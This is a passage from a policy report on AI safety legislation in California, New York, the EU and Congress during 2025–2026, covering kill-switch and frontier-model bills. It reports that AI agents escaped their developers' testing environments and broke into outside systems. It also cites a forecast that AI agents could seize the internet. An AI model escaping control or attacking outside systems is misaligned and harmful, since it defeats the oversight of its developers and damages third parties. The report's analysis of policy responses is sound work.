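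This is a strong objection to using a figure like 10% as if it came from flood records, but it is weaker against laws for collecting evidence, because poor evidence is a reason to collect more. It also doesn't show that the risk is small. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, identified a related bias in how the US government weighs costs and benefits. White House officials review rules that agencies propose, but nobody reviews an agency's decision to propose nothing. He argued that for catastrophes, doing nothing is usually the more dangerous mistake. He proposed regularly searching for measures whose benefits exceed their costs, a test that would also apply to AI laws.

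Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much harm a law does if the warning is wrong. SB 53 mostly requires large companies to publish documents that, according to its findings, the major developers were already producing voluntarily. SB 1047 could have kept a valuable model off the market because of a risk nobody could measure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) takes a middle position, calling required transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Opponents of writing the recombinant DNA guidelines into a statute also used this argument. But disclosure prevents a catastrophe only if someone who reads a worrying report can act on it, which in California would usually require a new law or the developer's consent.

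### Attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision in July by 99 votes to 1. Late that year, supporters of the provision tried and failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defense bill.

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Officials had to list "onerous" state laws, and the administration tied some federal broadband money to states' compliance, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Newsom Signs Executive Order to Strengthen AI Safeguards, Clashing with Federal Policy* (2026).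 In March 2026, the White House published a framework for a national AI policy.

An executive order can't repeal a state law. Congress can override one, and a court can strike one down if it conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois passed its law the following summer. The order may still have made states more cautious, since New York's rewrite made its law more like California's, which weakened the complaint about conflicting rules. But Hochul gave a different reason for the rewrite, and legislators were already negotiating under heavy lobbying before the order.

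Critics of the state laws have a reasonable point that one national standard would be simpler for companies and would protect people in all 50 states. SB 53 gives way where federal law overrides it, and lets companies report incidents under an equivalent federal rule if the state approves that rule. The proposed ten-year ban, by contrast, would have blocked state laws without putting a federal one in their place. In the recombinant DNA dispute, both sides expected federal safety rules to accompany any override. By November 2026, members of both parties in Congress were sponsoring their own safety bills for frontier models (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

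### What Europe postponed

The EU also came under pressure to ease its rules, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The part that amends the AI Act came into force on July 27, 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

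The EU delayed protections against familiar harms, such as an unfair rejection for a job, but kept to its schedule for the rules aimed at catastrophes. The duties for developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine those developers in August 2026.

This is the opposite of what Jonathan Wiener's account of neglected catastrophes would suggest, but the reason may be mostly practical. The high-risk duties affect thousands of businesses and depend on technical standards that were not ready, whereas the systemic-risk duties affect only a few very large companies, several of which had already published similar safety plans. Rules like these are easier to keep in place when few companies have to change what they do.

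### California returns to the vetoed ideas

In the summer of 2026, AI models from leading developers broke out of their testing environments and attacked outside computer systems. SB 53 did not clearly require the companies to report these incidents, because nobody was physically hurt. On September 18 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including outside safety evaluators inside AI companies and a "kill switch" for their models. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted that Newsom had vetoed some of the same measures two years earlier.

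Newsom had also signed two laws that year creating a system to verify and register independent AI auditors, but neither required developers to use an auditor. The agencies' report went much further in November, recommending that the state write minimum safety standards, require independent testing from training onward, and have the power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Under its recommendations, the state could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

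These proposals restore much of what SB 1047 contained, and some go further. If they pass, they will count as laws that followed both a forecast and a near miss, since Newsom heard the forecast in 2024 and rejected the strongest measures. He had agreed earlier that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but this made little difference until models escaped. Having detailed proposals already available helped him move quickly, as Kingdon's theory would predict. Wiener said he was glad his 2024 framework was still guiding policy.

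These measures remain recommendations, and a Massachusetts bill shows how easily such measures can stall. In July 2026 the state Senate passed an economic development bill that would require independent evaluators to test the most capable AI models for catastrophic risk. The House version has no such provision. The two chambers were still negotiating in early December, and the requirement will lapse if they don't agree by January 5, 2027, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026).

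## Did the AI warnings of September 2026 keep their force in Congress?

On September 8, 2026, an AI researcher named Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believed it could "kill us all by the end of the decade." Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. By the start of December, Congress had passed none of the AI safety bills before it. But AI had become an issue in the midterm elections, and members of the incoming majority were planning new bills for 2027.

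Solender reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) that Coxon had spent only four months at Anthropic and gave up his shares when he left. Two researchers who still worked there backed him publicly. One of them, Samuel Marks, wrote that AI developers believed their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed.

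### A forecast with near misses behind it

Besides expert opinion, Congress had the disclosures several companies had made over the summer that their AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had broken into other organizations' computer systems. These break-ins were near misses for most Americans, so a law passed in response would have followed both a forecast and a near miss.

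Legislators probably drafted most of the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act before they heard about the OpenAI incident. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of a broad AI law on June 4 and introduced its safety part as the FRONTIER Act on July 23. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) was introduced the same day, but a copy of it is dated July 13. OpenAI had disclosed the incident, which it called "unprecedented", only days before the bills were introduced, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

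Lawmakers used the incident at once, however. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Erin Houchin pointed out that an AI system had escaped its developer's testing environment that week.

Congress already had several bills to consider when the September warnings came, whereas the extinction statement of 2023 had reached legislators with no bill attached. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced even the most drastic proposal, a ban on superintelligence, on September 3, five days before Coxon resigned. A shortage of proposals therefore can't explain why Congress didn't act.

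### From alarm to recess

On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the senators were again arguing about how far the bill should go. The House had four working days left before the election. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session on AI, and a group of House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to postpone the recess. According to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, Johnson replied that rushing into an emergency session would lose the race with China. On September 14, President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax".

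Cooperation between the parties peaked on September 15, when Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill to test advanced AI. They wrote that recent hacking by AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger, as Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). But Roll Call reported in *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) that Republican senators hardly discussed AI at their policy lunch that day, and that their whip, John Barrasso, did not expect a vote.

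By the next morning, the window for action before the election was "essentially shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). That day Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which skips the usual debate and vote but fails if any senator objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead. Kennedy refused, saying another study could cause more delay, according to *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026).

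On September 29, Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, who were negotiating the main bipartisan Senate bill, said there would be no committee action before the election (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, sought unanimous consent for a different bill, but Cruz objected.

Neither objection shows that a majority of senators opposed a law. The sponsors lacked an agreed text and time on the Senate floor, which the leadership controls. In about three weeks, the warnings led to letters, bills and two failed requests for quick passage, but no committee vote on any of the main bills.

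### What the bills would do

The table covers the main bills on catastrophic risk. None of them is a law.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Central measure | Progress by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Energy Department tests advanced models | Introduced, not passed |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Safety plans, audits and emergency orders | Introduced July 23; Trahan is rewriting it |
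| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Government can order a shutdown | Introduced July 23, not passed |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Kennedy (R) | Companies must be able to shut down models | Paul blocked quick passage on September 16 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI | Introduced in September, not passed |
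| AI Safety Board bill | Warner (D), Schatz (D) | Binding standards and government access 45 days before release | Cruz blocked quick passage on September 29 |
| Senate negotiators' bill | Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Developers must show they take reasonable precautions | Not introduced when talks stalled on September 29 |

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that grow with the size of the developer, for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations:

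- Every developer of such a model would have to publish a report on its capabilities and risks by the time of release.
- A developer with revenue above $50 million that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would also have to publish and follow a safety plan, and undergo an independent audit every year.
- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending would also need a licensed outside organization to keep judging whether its precautions were adequate.

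The bill would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Its thresholds of about 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage are the same as those in the state laws. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on new evidence. California's SB 53 gives no official this power. The bill would also require developers to report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. Its ordinary fines of up to $1 million would apply per violation per day, so a month-long breach could cost 30 times SB 53's maximum.

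In exchange, states would lose the right to set their own rules on disclosure, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. The summary cites the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind of law this would block.

The bill's test for adequate precautions would be difficult to apply. It requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If the benefits are worth $10 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the model passes only if the chance of catastrophe is below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies here, because no assessor can reliably tell a 0.1% chance from a 10% chance.

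Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's kill-switch bill requires less judgment before an emergency. It would cover companies earning at least $500 million a year from a model that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. These companies would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut down the model, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) gives the maximum fines as $2 million a day for lacking a switch and $20 million a day for defying an order. Either maximum would exceed the average daily revenue of a company earning $500 million a year.

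Paul's worry about doctors' software is a weak objection to a bill this narrow. A more serious weakness is that a company can switch off only the computers it controls, so the bill would do little about a stolen copy of a model.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would have the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control. Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted to make it reliable. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) objected that developers would have to hand over detailed information before releasing a model, and that the bill could lead to nationalization.

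Sanders and Casar's bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. According to Crowell & Moring, the abilities that define superintelligence in the bill include speeding up AI research, entering secured systems without permission, and continuing to run when a person tries to stop it. AI agents had already entered secured systems that summer, so whether the ban would cover existing models depends heavily on how many of the criteria a model must meet.

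### The calendar, the president and the states

One explanation for the stall is that Congress ran out of time. Prospects were already poor in June. Asked that month whether Congress could pass an AI law in 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell answered, "It's June." Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reported that many Democrats preferred to wait until after the election, when they might have more control over the law. The same warnings might have had more effect in March.

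Trump's opposition would have mattered at any time of year. He said existing powers over AI companies were sufficient, and Reuters took this as a sign that he wouldn't sign a bill with new rules (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, carried by Ya Libnan, 2026). Republican legislators had little reason to spend scarce time on a bill he might veto, especially one that would have divided them before an election.

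The senators also disagreed about substance. Cruz thought Warner's bill gave the safety board too much authority and wanted a role for independent judges. He wanted federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state laws, while Cantwell opposed overriding those laws with a weak federal standard. A similar dispute over preemption had helped defeat the recombinant DNA bills in 1978.

### A pledge at the White House

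Trump had lunch with technology executives while the Senate was declining to take up Warner's bill. He and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) then signed a one-page accord. It calls for each company to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor to assess them, and make an independent board committee responsible for ensuring that problems are fixed.

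Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties and doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA were not law either, but a researcher who broke them could lose a grant.

The text says it may make sense to turn these steps into laws over time, and a future bill could borrow from it. But in the short run it probably reduced the pressure on Congress. Asked about AI after the meeting, Johnson praised the industry's statement of principles and promised only further deliberation (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026). Senator Brian Schatz doubted that companies preparing for record-breaking stock offerings would put safety ahead of profit.

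### Anthropic writes a bill

In October it emerged that Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above California's thresholds for a catastrophe. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to block the model, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary issue an order first. Companies could pay their own evaluators, provided the fee didn't depend on the findings, and federal law would override some state laws (CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

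Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, was much harsher. He argued that the government must be able to stop a dangerous model before defending the decision in court, because losing control of one might be irreversible. He also thought it foolish to offer a compromise designed for an earlier Congress when the summer's incidents had strengthened the case for acting and control of the House was about to change.

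Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft was a starting point and left out some things the company wanted. He said it required companies to report when a model broke out and reached outside systems, and let a court halt a model's use inside the company. His reply answers part of Mowshowitz's complaint that the summer's hacks would have fallen below the damage threshold. Companies would have had to report the hacks, but the government still couldn't have blocked the models because of them.

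In June, the government made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, which partly supports Trump's claim that he already has enough power. Mowshowitz accepts that the government has this power in practice, but thinks its improvised use did lasting damage to trust in American technology. A statute that set clear grounds for suspension and allowed a quick appeal would be better for both sides. But Anthropic's draft would also forbid other federal agencies to suspend a model on their own, so a poorly designed statute could leave the government slower to act than it is now. Cimino says the draft would not replace national security powers or export controls.

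The draft did not include Amodei's call for slower development. Cimino said the ideas in Amodei's September essay were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether they could be written into law. He said the company would spend the coming months exploring how the government could adjust the whole industry's pace when the risks warranted it. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, had already told AI companies to regulate themselves and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", CBS News reported.

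### What the election changed

Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

This is the best evidence that concern survived the recess, but the question combined two subjects, so a voter angry about a data center's effect on the electricity bill counts the same as one who fears extinction. Voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centers, so much of the 56% may have had little to do with Coxon's warning.

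Eight weeks is also too short to show that attention will last. If concern about AI faded with the three-year half-life used earlier for flood insurance, about 96% of the increase would have remained on election day.

The attention has already led to small changes in Congress. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by two Democrats and one Republican. The caucus plans to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions, but it can't send a bill to the floor. A select committee on AI would have higher standing, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker in January, had not ruled out a select committee as of October.

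Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act. The new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, widen incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build better AI. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Her bill would then be stronger, but she could lose the Republican votes she needs.

Most bills require 60 votes in the Senate, so even a united Democratic caucus would need four Republican votes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so the Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

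Several people with AI bills ready are about to enter Congress or gain influence there. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's vetoed SB 1047 and its successor, has won a House seat and wants federal safety standards with independent verification. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed campaigned for a ban on superintelligence. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill that would ban models capable of self-improvement until federal safeguards exist and impose criminal penalties on employees who release unauthorized systems.

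By December, the September warnings had led to no votes or laws, the measures that count most, though work on bills and new organizations had continued and probably grown. It seems more accurate to say that momentum moved into the election than that it vanished, but that view will be hard to defend if the new Congress only holds hearings in 2027 and passes nothing.

### Does Congress need a disaster first?

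Warner told the Associated Press, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment" (*Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing*, Business Standard, 2026). The article's examples of quick action in Washington, the 2008 financial rescue and the COVID-19 response, came after the harm had begun. Schatz seemed to accept the same pattern when he said the Senate should return early from recess if AI caused a "catastrophic event", but could otherwise wait until after the election.

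People who worry about AI often hope for a "warning shot", an incident frightening enough to bring about a law but not bad enough to do great harm. This report calls such an incident a near miss. The summer's break-ins were about as clear an example as one could expect, yet Congress had not passed a law four months later. This weakens the idea that a warning shot is enough but doesn't refute it, because major laws often take longer than four months even when nobody is blocking them.

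Better evidence suggests that a disaster is not necessary. Congress passed the ozone clause of 1977 without one, and California and New York passed AI laws before the break-ins. The break-ins later moved Governor Newsom toward measures he had once vetoed. In Washington, the president and the speaker, who had the most power to stop a bill, were not persuaded. Similarly, in the derivatives case of 1998, a near miss did not change the minds of the officials who had already opposed new rules.

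Paul and Johnson have a reasonable argument for taking more time, since a hurried law could cover harmless software or slow useful work while other countries carry on. That justifies careful drafting, but it doesn't justify waiting for people to die, because if the first AI catastrophe were as large as Coxon fears, no Congress would be left to learn from it.

### Were the forecasters crying wolf?

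Some legislators discounted the warning because it was so extreme. A senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that people who bring such predictions usually damage their own credibility. This reaction would be sensible if AI experts had a record of exaggerating.

However, their past forecasts of AI progress can test only part of the warning. A forecast of catastrophe combines at least two claims: that AI will soon become extremely capable, and that people will then fail to control it. Suppose a legislator gave the first a 40% chance and the second a 10% chance, for a combined risk of 4%. If AI then improves faster than expected and the legislator raises the first to 80%, the combined risk doubles to 8%, but the 10% is as uncertain as before. Evidence about control has to come from other sources, such as safety tests and the summer's break-ins.

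The absence of a catastrophe since September is hardly evidence against the warnings. A legislator might start out thinking that a 10% chance of catastrophe over ten years and a 0.1% chance are equally likely to be right. By the method used earlier for quiet years, a full year without a catastrophe should lower their confidence in the 10% estimate only from 50% to 49.7%.

Amodei made a more testable prediction in September. According to CNA, he worried that AI agents acting together might seize "the entire internet" within six months to a year. That range runs from March to September 2027, when the new Congress will probably be working on its bills. He said only that a takeover could happen, so he would not be proved wrong if none had happened by then. But opponents of the bills would very likely call his warning a false alarm, and they would have a better case than they do against the longer-term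 forecasts.
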